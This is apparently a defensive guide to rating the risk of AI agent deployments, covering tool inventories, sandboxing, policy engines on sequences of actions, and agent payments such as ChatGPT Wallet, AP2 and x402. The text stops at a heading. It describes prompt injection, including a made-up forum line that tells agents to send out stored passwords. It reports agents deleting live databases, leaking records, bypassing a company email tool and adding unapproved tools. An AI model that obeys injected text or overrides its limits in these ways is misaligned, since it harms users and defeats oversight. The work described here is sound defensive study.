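# Tools, money and anonymity in AI agent deployment: rating the risk and deciding what to oversee first

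## What an agent deployment consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software or services to reach a goal, with limited human direction at each step. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An agent can answer a question about flights, as a chatbot does, but it can also search the airline's site, pick a fare and book the seat. Companies use agents to write and test code, answer customers and update records, and some agents now buy goods or trade.

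There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its guidance for organisations, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It instead describes features that agents commonly share, namely some independent planning and action over several steps towards a user's goal. The US standards institute, NIST (2026), has a more concrete definition of an agent system, which requires at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools".

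The same model can be part of very different systems, so anyone judging whether an agent is safe to run needs to assess the whole deployment. A deployment is one agent in use, meaning a model together with its tools, permissions, hosting and operator. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts an agent as deployed once it is in use, even if only inside the organisation that built it. The paper concentrates on this stage because tests before release cannot account for the tools and services that people connect afterwards.

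### From a model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot open a file or send money. If someone asks it to solve a problem, it lists steps for a person to carry out; "you become its hands", as Granados wrote in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026).

Scaffolding, which some developers call a harness, closes that gap by calling the model repeatedly. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why last night's sales report failed. The scaffolding sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model's output names a tool and its inputs, such as a log reader and a time. The scaffolding runs the log reader, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The next output may request a change to a line of code, and the following one may request a test run. The cycle continues until the model's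 output marks the task as finished or the scaffolding reaches a limit on steps or cost. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), an essay from a company that hosts open AI models, reduces the pattern to one line of code: `while llm_should_continue(): execute_next_step()`.

In this arrangement, the model has no direct access to the log or the code. It sends requests to the scaffolding, which can refuse them or hold them until a person approves. IMDA therefore advises organisations to block a forbidden tool with access controls instead of relying on a written instruction not to use it. Access controls prevent the tool's use even if the model fails to follow instructions, because the scaffolding will not run it.

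A tool is a function or service that an agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model. Many tools also need credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or access tokens that open a particular account. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, describes three ways ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive: a dedicated Drive tool, a browser plus the user's login, or a tool that runs code plus an access token. An assessor who checks only for the Drive tool will miss the other two.

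The last two components are memory and hosting. Memory is information that the system stores and feeds back to the model later, within a task or across many. It makes an agent more useful to a regular user, but a customer's details may still be stored days later. Hosting is the machine and network on which the agent runs. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, points out that the same agent has different data access and different stakes on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

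Developers used to write separate code for each connection between a model and an outside system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, replaces this custom code. A company publishes an MCP server, a small program that offers one or more tools, and any agent whose software supports the protocol can call those tools. Stein describes MCP as the dominant open protocol for agent tools, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

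A tool that is easy to connect through a shared standard is not necessarily trustworthy. IMDA gives the example of an untrusted MCP server that contains code to steal the user's data.

### Who is involved

Agent deployments typically involve four kinds of party. The developer builds the model or other parts of the agent, such as its scaffolding. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and can be expected to take responsibility for it. The user gives the agent instructions. A provider supplies something the agent needs, such as the model, computing power, a website, a tool or a payment service.

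Much of the literature uses "deployer" roughly where we use "operator", but the terms don't match exactly. Chan and colleagues use "deployer" for whoever runs an AI system and serves it to users, which can include a company that only offers a model for others to build on. We call such a company a provider if someone unconnected to it uses its model to run their own agent.

One organisation often fills several roles. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both developer and operator, and its employees are the users. More often, the roles are split among different organisations. A retailer might rent a model from one company, buy the scaffolding from another, connect an MCP server that a hobbyist maintains and run the agent on a cloud host's machines. IMDA warns that such chains diffuse accountability and tells organisations to define each party's responsibilities in their contracts.

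Chan and colleagues observe that the deployer generally has access to all of an agent's outputs, while a tool provider sees only what concerns its own service. An airline's website, for example, receives a booking but not the instruction that led to it or the forty other bookings the same agent made elsewhere. Evidence of harm may therefore be spread across several companies, none of which has reason to worry about the part it sees.

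### Capability, autonomy, action space and accountability

People who call an agent "powerful" may mean that its model is clever, that it works without asking for permission, or that it has access to a great deal. These properties are separate from each other and from whether anyone can be held accountable for the agent.

Capability is what the model can do well. According to Stein, an agent's ability to pursue a complicated goal depends on the quality of the model, how much text the model can take in at once and the memory system around it. A very capable model can mislead its user even without tools, but it needs tools to delete a database.

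Autonomy is how much the agent does without asking, and it depends on configuration. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has permission settings that determine when it must stop for a person's approval, and one option skips all approvals. Turning on that option increases the agent's autonomy without changing its model or tools.

The action space is the set of actions that the agent's tools allow it to take. IMDA uses two versions of a software engineering agent to show how this differs from autonomy. The first can search and read any file unprompted but cannot write to files or reach external systems. The second can browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. The first version has more autonomy but a smaller action space. Published scales do not always separate the two. The top level of Hugging Face's scale is an agent that writes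 and runs new code, which describes a tool as much as a degree of independence. In contrast, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy as one of four separate dimensions.

Accountability depends on whether an injured party or an authority can find the operator and hold them responsible. The model, the settings and the list of tools don't determine this. A mediocre agent with two tools and no traceable operator may be harder to deal with than an excellent one run by a bank with a compliance department.

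Mixing these up leads people to choose the wrong remedy. If a company switches to a weaker model, the agent still has all its credentials. Adding approval steps doesn't help a victim find out whose agent caused the harm.

### Four deployments of one model

Four invented deployments show how far apart these properties can lie. Assume that all of them run on the same model.

| Deployment | What it can do | Money | Who answers for it |
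|---|---|---|---|
| A: research assistant | Search and read; change nothing | None | A named user |
| B: coding agent | Run commands on a computer, with credentials for live systems | None of its own | A known company |
| C: purchasing agent | Order goods from online shops | A card with a 500-dollar monthly limit | A registered operator |
| D: trading agent | Trade from rented computing power | A self-custody wallet | Unknown |

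Deployment A can be wrong, and an attacker can deliberately make it wrong by hiding instructions in a web page. But as Stein notes, an agent can act on malicious instructions only if it has tools to act with. A can do damage only through its user, who may not believe what it reports.

B has no budget, but it could still do the most expensive damage of the four. Its command line lets it run almost any program on the machine, and its production credentials give it access to the live systems that the company's customers depend on. Stein cites agents in real use that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. The company can at least revoke the credentials, restore whatever it has backed up and apologise to the people affected, because it knows who they are.

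C and D move money in very different ways. In a card payment, the shop sends a request through a card network to the bank that issued the card, and the bank approves or refuses it. The bank knows its customer, can block the card, and often lets the customer dispute a charge. C's limit therefore holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the bank enforces it.

In a blockchain payment, the payer signs a transfer with a secret key and sends it to a network of computers, which check the signature and add the transfer to a shared ledger. The holder of a self-custody wallet keeps the signing keys, so no bank or exchange approves its transactions. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, the payer ordinarily cannot reverse it and must rely on the recipient to return the money. Stein therefore lists cryptocurrency transfer tools among those that can cause immediate and irreversible financial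 loss.

D also has an operator in the ordinary sense, since somebody rented the computers and put money in the wallet, but nobody outside the deployment knows who. IMDA advises tying every agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. That advice is sound for B and C, but it is meant for organisations that want to comply, and none is visible for D.

### The claim to test

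The four deployments suggest that permissions generally make an agent both more useful and harder to govern. Harder to govern here means that harm by the agent is harder to detect, trace, stop and repair.

Several sources link the risks of agents to the capabilities that make them useful. IMDA calls access to sensitive data and the ability to change things "double-edged swords". Hugging Face argues that safety risks arise from the very benefits that motivate people to build agents. Its example is an agent with enough access to someone's bank account to shop for them conveniently, which is also enough access to drain the account. This reasoning seems sound as far as it goes, since any tool that can send email can send the wrong email.

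Rating the risk of agent deployments still relies mostly on reasoning from examples. Stein comes closest to measuring it, with a survey of 177,436 tools, but the survey counts what developers published and people downloaded, not the harm that followed. Stein also says that a large action space is not itself a harm.

However, some permissions add difficulty but hardly any usefulness. IMDA gives the example of broad web search for a coding assistant that already has up-to-date software documentation. Other permissions add a lot of usefulness and only modest difficulty. IMDA reports on Dayos, an automation company that let an agent handle its internal IT requests after scoring each type by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30%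 need an engineer's approval before the agent acts, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to live systems. These figures describe one company's own system. Like other security officers, I would be uneasy about placing password resets in the low-severity tier, because thieves often use them to take over accounts.

The Dayos case suggests that some permissions add much more usefulness than others for the same added difficulty, so an assessor need not always trade one against the other. A deployment can also be more difficult in some respects and less so in others. Anyone can see D's transfers on a public blockchain as they happen, while only the bank, the card network, the shops and the operator can see C's card purchases. Harm by D may therefore be easier for an outsider to detect than harm by C, but far harder to trace to a person, stop or repair.

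## Tool access: listing what an agent can do

An assessment starts with a tool inventory, a list of every tool that the agent's scaffolding will run when the model requests it. The assessor should take this list from the scaffolding's configuration rather than the product description, because one connection can bring in many tools. Stein found that most MCP servers bundle tools with different kinds of effect, so the same server may offer one tool that reads files and another that edits them. The inventory should list each tool separately, with the credentials it uses.

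For each tool, the assessor answers four questions:

1. Does it read, reason or act? A reading tool fetches data, like a web search or a database query. A reasoning tool works on data without changing anything outside the agent, like a calculator or a planner. An action tool changes something: it edits a file, sends an email or runs code.
2. Is it narrow or general? A narrow tool works in one constrained setting, such as a single company's ticket search. A general tool opens up an unconstrained one, such as the whole web or a whole computer.
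3. What is at stake? The entry should describe the worst plausible call in this particular deployment.
4. Can someone undo its effects? If so, the entry should name who would do it and how long it would take.

The first two questions follow Stein's classification. To rate stakes, Stein used a US Department of Labor survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. The survey is good enough for comparing thousands of tools but too coarse for assessing a single deployment, because it scores the occupation a tool supports, not the system behind the tool. A database query would get the same score on a test copy, where the stakes are trivial, as on live patient records, where they are serious.

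Stein's scheme has no entry for reversibility, though Stein suggests adding one. An assessor needs one, because a company can restore a deleted table from a backup but nobody can recall a leaked medical record.

### The inventory for deployment B

Deployment B is the coding agent with a command line and credentials for its company's live systems. An ordinary inventory for it might look like this:

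| Tool | Effect | Scope | Worst plausible call | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code repository | Reads | Narrow | Exposes a password left in the code | No, but the company can change the password |
| Search the web for documentation | Reads | General | Brings an attacker's text into the task | Nothing to undo until another tool acts |
| Plan subtasks | Reasons | Narrow | Produces a bad plan | Yes |
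| Query the customer database | Reads | Narrow | Exposes personal records | No |
| Edit files on a separate branch | Acts | Narrow | Adds a flaw that reviewers miss | Yes, through version control |
| Release code to the live service | Acts | Narrow | Takes the service down | Usually, by restoring the previous version |
| Run commands | Acts | General | Deletes the live database and its backups | Perhaps not |

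Without the last row, B looks manageable. It would have two action tools, each with a clear way to undo its actions, and the company could concentrate on protecting the customer records.

The last row, running commands, lets B get around the limits in most of the other rows. If the company removes the release tool, B can still run the release script from the command line with the same credentials. If the database tool allows only queries but the machine also stores a database password that permits deletion, B can delete data with a one-line command. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that bypasses the email tool its company controls by writing its own function for sending email. An assessor should therefore read "run commands" as "do anything that this machine's accounts and network connection allow", and rate it accordingly.

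A browser has the same effect wherever the user is logged in. Stein contrasts the browser with a cryptocurrency transfer tool, which is risky but has an obvious purpose that a rule can refer to. A browser can download malware in the same way it downloads a file the task needs. Claude Code's settings reflect this difference. They can permit or block specific narrow tools but leave potentially risky general ones, such as fetching data from websites, for the user to review.

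General tools also differ in how easily someone can check afterwards what an agent did with them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares mouse clicks with shell commands and direct calls to software interfaces. Clicks work on almost any visible program, but a small error in position or timing can hit the wrong button, and someone reading a log can learn little from a click alone. A shell command is often easier to audit, but one command can affect far more files or processes. A single click can still do harm, for example by confirming a deletion.

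Even an accurate inventory goes out of date. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that its company approved to write code and run tests. The agent then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its credentials remain valid because they aren't tied to its list of tools. Zhou proposes a certificate containing a hash, a short code computed from the whole tool list. Any change to the list would change the hash and block access until a person reauthorised the agent.

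This is a sensible idea with two gaps. For closed-source tools, the fingerprint covers only the published name, version and interface, so a supplier could change the underlying code unnoticed. The fingerprint also would not change when B writes a new script, because the command line was already on the list.

### How common these tools are

B is not unusual. Stein's survey of the tools that developers publish for agents is the largest available, and it shows a shift towards tools that act.

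Stein collected 73,338 possible MCP servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry. Stein then removed duplicates, unrated entries and pages that were not servers, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified each tool. To check the classifications, people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing the model's answers. Their labels matched the model's for 81% of tools on reading, reasoning or acting, but only 72% on narrow or general, so the narrow-or-general results deserve less trust.

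Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on the two main public package registries, which covered 3,854 of the servers. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the sixteen months, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. General tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools with some ability to act. Browser automation and computer control account for much of the change.

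Software development accounts for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as systems administration. Finance is the exception, with more action tools than expected given its stakes. In a trial with UK financial authorities, Stein used the same method to track servers that can execute payments. Their number rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

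Agents also increasingly help write the tools that other agents use. Stein searched each server's history for traces of AI help, such as an AI system named as co-author. The share of new servers with such traces in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, since many developers don't label AI help.

The usage figures count downloads rather than tool calls. A download shows that someone installed a server, perhaps to try it once, and download counts miss tools that run on a remote host. Stein also counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so installing a browser package with twenty action tools adds twenty times as much to the action total as installing a package with one. Without this weighting, only 36% of published tools are action tools. The 65% figure therefore describes what popular packages offer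 to agents, and is weak evidence of what agents do with them.

Stein acknowledges that the spread of general tools also weakens this kind of monitoring. A regulator who sees a million browser installations cannot tell whether the agents are testing web pages or buying shares.

### Harmless tools in harmful sequence

A tool-by-tool inventory can also miss risks that come from using tools in sequence. Kaptein and colleagues point out that reading a database and sending an email are each normal, but doing one after the other may leak the database. Ordinary access control can't distinguish a safe sequence from a harmful one because it checks only whether the agent may use each tool, regardless of what the agent did before.

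This can happen to B without an attacker. An engineer asks it to find out why one customer's invoice fails. B queries the customer database and finds the record that triggers the error. It then copies the record into a bug report on the public bug tracker run by the invoicing library's maker.

An attacker can deliberately cause such sequences through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent will read. This works because the scaffolding adds tool results to the same text that holds the user's request. As Zhou notes, the model receives all of it as one stream of tokens, the small units of text it processes. There is no reliable boundary between the user's request and the contents of a web page.

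Suppose B searches for an error message and opens a forum page. One line on the page is an instruction for AI agents to collect the machine's stored passwords and send them to an address "for diagnosis". The model may then output a command that does this, and the scaffolding will run it because B is allowed to run commands. The attack would have come through the search tool, which looked like one of the least risky entries in the table.

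Some models follow injected instructions very often. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, ran an agent on DeepSeek's chat model through AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Without any added defence, the injected instructions succeeded in 90.3% of 949 cases. The test covered only one model and one style of attack, and other models may be less vulnerable.

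Both mistakes and attacks have caused real losses. The deleted databases that Stein cites include a software firm's, which a coding tool from the company Replit wiped in July 2025. Stein also refers to criminals who manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sidik and Rokach describe a flaw in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source personal agent, that let a single malicious web page take over all the agent's tools. They also report an attack that spread password-stealing software through a fifth of OpenClaw's public registry of add-ons.

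These accounts come second-hand, from news reports, security companies and vulnerability records. They establish that such losses happen, but not how often.

### What the tools buy

The evidence on benefits is much better, at least for software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many developers who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately.

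The study separates three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which only suggests code as a person types, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40%. The increase was 140% for developers who also used agents that edit files and run code under live supervision, and 180% for those who added agents that work alone and hand in finished changes.

Commits rose from 1.4 to 2.4 times the starting level when agents gained access to files and code execution, and then to 2.8 times when live supervision ended. Most of the gain seems to have come with the tools, and comparatively little with the extra autonomy. The models also improved over the same years, which confounds the comparison. Still, a company may not need to give up supervision to get most of the benefit.

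The gains are smaller for measures closer to finished software. The 180% increase in commits corresponds to 50% more projects and only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as review. If AI multiplies the earlier stage's output by A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

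[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how heavily the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The data fit a σ of 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the stage's output by 21%. An unlimited amount raises it by only 26%, because people still have to check and assemble what the agents produce.

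There is an obvious temptation in that result. If human review is the bottleneck, a company can ship more by reviewing less.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses one company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the shared code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits.

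Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. That rise also reflects everything else that changed at the company, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. However, nobody assigned the tools at random, and two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with practice, and they regard the company as closer to a best case than to an average one.

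Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The rate at which developers reversed earlier changes stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that rate would not reveal security holes or gradual decline.

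AI use does not inevitably reduce human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in public AI repositories from 224 organisations, pull requests with traces of AI had a lower human review rate, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very prolific contributors may account for most of it.

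This matters for B because the inventory depends on reviewers. A flaw introduced by editing files is listed as reversible, but someone has to notice it first.

### Granting only what the task needs

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. It dates from the 1970s, and security teams routinely apply it to staff accounts. Agents often start with more access than their task requires. Sidik and Rokach found that OpenClaw offers about fifteen tools in every session, including the command line, even when the task is to summarise a document, which needs only one.

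The simplest remedy is to choose tools for each task instead of for each agent. To fix an ordinary bug, B needs the repository, a way to edit files and a place to run tests, but not the customer database or any live credentials. The company can give it a command line inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that contains no passwords and can reach only a few approved addresses. When a task requires changing live data, an engineer can issue a credential that covers one database and expires after an hour.

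Limiting an agent's access has drawbacks. If the live service fails at night, the sandboxed B cannot check the live data to find out why, so an engineer has to get up and fetch the logs. If a company sets the limits too tightly, its staff will also approve broad exceptions just to get their work done.

Sidik and Rokach built a system that automatically limits which tools an agent can use. It predicts the type of task from the user's first message, shows the agent only the tools for that type, and blocks the others in the agent's software. For summarising tasks, this cut the number of tools from fifteen to four. On AgentDojo, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only slightly, from 90.7% to 89.7%.

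Unfortunately, the success rate of the attacks barely fell, from 90.3% to 88.9%, and in the banking tasks it stayed at 92.4%. Sidik and Rokach say this is because the attack hides instructions in what tools return, while their system controls which tools the agent can call. A banking assistant needs its transfer tool, so scoping leaves that tool available and an attacker can misuse it.

Their system did better on attacks that need a forbidden tool. In a separate run of 500 tasks, it stopped all 70 attempts to use the command line, but the rule blocks every such attempt, good or bad, which would leave B unable to work. The system also blocked about 22 harmless requests to write files. Scoping is well worth doing because it removes whole classes of harm with little downside when a task has no use for the tool, but it does little about misuse of the tools that remain.

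### Rules on sequences of actions

Rules on sequences of actions are meant to cover that remainder. Such a rule specifies whether an agent may send email after reading customer records, not only whether it may send email.

Kaptein and colleagues formalise this with a policy engine, software that sits between the agent and its tools and receives each proposed action before it runs. Every rule takes four inputs: which agent is acting, what it has done so far in the task, what it proposes to do next, and what the organisation's other agents have done. The rule outputs the probability that the action would break it. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent and the type of action.

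One rule covers leaks. The engine records the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has touched, as a share of the maximum. If the agent then tries to send anything outside the company, the rule returns that share. Another rule requires human approval before a high-risk agent takes any external action. A third stops information from passing between two sides of a bank that must not share it, even through two different agents.

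For B, two rules would deal with the cases above. Once B has read customer records, the engine holds any outgoing message until a person has looked at it. Once B has read text from the open web, the engine refuses any command that uses live credentials until the task ends. The first rule would catch the bug report containing the invoice record. The second would stop B from using those credentials to follow the instructions on the forum page, but it would also stop B from looking up an error message online and then repairing the live service, which is a normal way to make a repair.

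The lost usefulness grows as rules accumulate. Kaptein and colleagues combine the outputs by calculating the chance that the action breaks at least one rule:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ),

where each π is one rule's output. Ten rules that each return a mild 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40, which might be enough to halt an action that no single rule would have stopped. An engine that blocks everything has a perfect safety record and completes no work. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend running new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have done, and checking the results against real tasks before enforcing them.

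Sending doubtful cases to a person only partly solves the problem, because reviewers who face hundreds of requests may start to approve them by reflex. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests approved without comment held steady at about half, while commented reviews became scarcer. Some of those silent approvals surely followed a careful reading, but nobody can tell which ones.

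All of this is still a proposal, and Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. Their paper describes a product from Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with. The team concedes that the product's scores indicate how serious a concern is and are not yet measured probabilities.

They also acknowledge that the engine can miss sequences run from the command line. If B writes a script that reads the customer database and posts the result to a website, the engine may detect only one step, "run script". To apply the rules, the company has to run the script in a sandbox that reports each file the script opens and each connection it makes. Without the sandbox, B can use the command line to get around the rules on sequences as easily as the list of permissions.

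## Financial access: deciding what an agent may spend

The tool inventory lists a payment tool but does not show how much the agent can spend or who could stop it. Spending authority is what an agent may do with money, from proposing a purchase to controlling funds on its own. The assessor should record this authority separately from the inventory, along with the largest sum the agent can access.

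Rating an agent's financial risk requires knowing both its authority to spend and the sum it can reach. An agent with sole control of a wallet holding 20 dollars can lose only that amount, while an agent that needs a person's approval for each payment from a company's main account can lose far more if that person carelessly approves one payment.

### Steps of spending authority

The table lists the steps in order. The last column shows who bears the loss from a bad purchase before anyone complains, disputes the charge or sues.

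| Spending authority | New work it allows | Who can refuse or reverse a payment | Who bears the loss at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money | Analyse spending, compare prices | There is no payment | Nobody, unless a person acts on bad advice |
| Propose a purchase | Choose goods and fill a basket | The person paying, the bank and the shop | The buyer, as in any purchase |
| Pay after human approval | Complete the checkout | The person, before each payment; the bank and the shop | The buyer |
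| Pay within a standing limit | Reorder supplies, buy when a price drops | The bank and the shop; the person only afterwards | The operator, up to the limit |
| Manage an account at discretion | Pay suppliers, move savings, trade | The bank or broker, which can also freeze the account | The account holder, up to the balance and any credit |
| Control a self-custody wallet | Hold funds and pay any address without opening an account | Usually nobody, though some token issuers can freeze funds | Whoever funded the wallet |

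An agent can do useful financial work without any money to spend. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a service that lets users connect their financial accounts and ask questions about their spending. Answering those questions requires only read access, so the main danger is a leak of the account data.

An agent that only proposes purchases still saves most of the effort of shopping. *When AI Picks Up The Tab* (2026), an analysis by the African law firm ENSafrica, gives the example of a consumer who wants running shoes within a budget. The agent finds suitable pairs, compares prices, picks a shop and prepares the order. If the consumer pays at the shop's checkout, the agent never handles the money. Letting the agent pay after approval would save the consumer only the last few clicks.

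A standing limit is a bigger change, because the agent can now buy things when nobody is watching. The person writes rules for purchases instead of judging each one. When the agent has discretion over an account, even the rules become vague ("keep the suppliers paid"), and the bank has little reason to question a payment that its customer has allowed in advance. The bank can still freeze the account if it notices something wrong.

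With a self-custody wallet, there is also no bank to refuse a transfer. An assessor should treat a wallet at an exchange that keeps the signing keys like a discretionary account, because the exchange can refuse a transfer.

A later step is not always more dangerous than an earlier one. A wallet that needs a human signature on every transfer keeps a person in control even though no bank is involved, so it may be safer than a company account with a large overdraft and no approvals.

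### Substitute card numbers

Most agents that shop will pay by card for the foreseeable future, because shops already take cards. Giving the agent the card number is the simplest method, but a bad one, because the number works at almost any shop and an attacker who gets the agent to reveal it can use it without the agent.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, describes a product that hides the user's card number from the agent. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and offered it first to Pro subscribers in the United States. It was OpenAI's second attempt at agent payments, after it shelved a checkout inside ChatGPT earlier in the year.

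A purchase goes as follows, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, a report in a payments trade publication:

1. The user adds a card once.
2. The agent finds the goods and prepares the order.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint or Face ID. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed.
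4. The card network issues a payment token, which is a substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date.
5. The shop charges the token through its existing checkout. The bank and the network still assess the payment and can decline it.

The agent and the shop never see the real card details. The token is created only after the user approves, so an attacker cannot steal it before then.

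However, the token protects the card number but not the choice of goods. ENSafrica points out that substitute credentials do not prevent fraud through a compromised account or a manipulated agent. For example, hidden instructions on a web page could steer the agent to a dishonest seller. The approval screen may show the right shoes at the right price, so the user sees nothing wrong and approves the order.

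Buyers keep the usual card protections. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, gives a defective item as an example of an eligible dispute. The shop remains responsible for delivery and returns.

Sellers can refuse an agent's purchases too, sometimes by accident. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may flag a legitimate purchase because software made it, and it has published guidance to help businesses recognise its agents. Some companies block agents deliberately. Constantin reports that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets, Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, and Schwab and JPMorgan are also blocking them. An operator who plans to let an agent spend money should check that the intended sellers will accept its purchases.

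OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. ChatGPT Wallet users would then set these limits in advance instead of approving each payment. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) welcomes the change and calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button, not an agent". Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and also founded an AI company.

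A family that buys one holiday a year has little to gain from letting an agent pay without approval, because searching and comparing take hours and approving takes seconds. The argument for skipping approval is stronger for a business that places fifty small orders a day, where the person approving them may soon stop reading them anyway.

### Signed mandates

When an agent buys something without anyone approving that purchase, the shop or bank needs other proof that the customer wanted it. This problem is the starting point for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. According to its documentation, today's payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, which isn't true when an agent makes the purchase.

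AP2 records what the user has authorised in a mandate, a digital statement protected by a cryptographic signature. The signer computes the signature from the exact text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes "2 boxes" to "20 boxes" after signing, the check fails.

The protocol links a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and the terms of sale, to a payment mandate, which authorises the payment. According to the documentation of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles the shopping itself, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

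The shop signs its offer first, and the checkout mandate contains the whole offer and the shop's signature. The signature on the customer's side therefore covers both. If the shop and the customer later disagree about the price, each has a copy of the same signed offer.

According to Eco, a payments vendor, the agent next sends the signed payment mandate to the company that holds the user's payment details, and to the card network if there is one. If the mandate passes their checks, the agent receives a payment credential, which it gives to the shop with the checkout mandate. The shop confirms that the order matches the one it created, then takes the payment. Receipts for the checkout and the payment complete the record, and the AP2 specification describes how the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

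AP2 also has a mode for purchases when the user is absent. The user signs open mandates in advance, which contain constraints instead of a finished order. These can limit which shops the agent may use and which items it may buy. Deployment C's operator could sign one for printer paper and toner from two named suppliers. An order for a games console would then fail the check, whatever the agent's reason for placing it.

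This works because software can compare an item with a list, but it can do little to check a booking against a request like "a nice hotel near the beach". More generally, Wagman points out that a signature can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives.

Evidence is also useful only if someone considers it, as the card's bank does in a dispute. AP2 also supports cryptocurrency payments, and a buyer who pays that way might have a perfect set of signed mandates but no bank to review them.

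### Paying per request in stablecoins

Cards suit ordinary purchases such as shoes, but their fees would exceed the price of a single weather reading that costs a tenth of a cent. An agent may need thousands of similarly cheap items, such as a page from a paid archive, a search or a minute of computing time.

x402 is an open standard for these payments. Its name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web reserved for payments and which websites rarely used. The agent's software asks a website for some data. The site replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay. The software signs a transfer for that amount and repeats the request with the signed transfer attached. The site, or a service working for it, checks the transfer, submits it to a blockchain and returns the data.

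The payment is normally in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar. The agent needs no card and no account with the seller, so a developer can let it buy from a site that it has just found and that the developer has never heard of.

That convenience comes without the usual remedies. No card issuer backs the purchase, so if the data turn out to be worthless, the buyer has to ask the seller for a refund, which nobody will bother to do for a tenth of a cent. The realistic risk is that a program gets stuck in a loop and buys the same reading all night.

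Control over an agent's spending depends on who holds the signing keys. A wallet company that holds them can enforce a limit or stop a payment before signing it, but if the keys are on the agent's own machine, the agent's software can sign any payment the model initiates. The same x402 payment can come from an account with a strict limit or from a self-custody wallet, so an assessor who notes "pays through x402" also needs to record who holds the keys.

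### Purchases that are authorised but wrong

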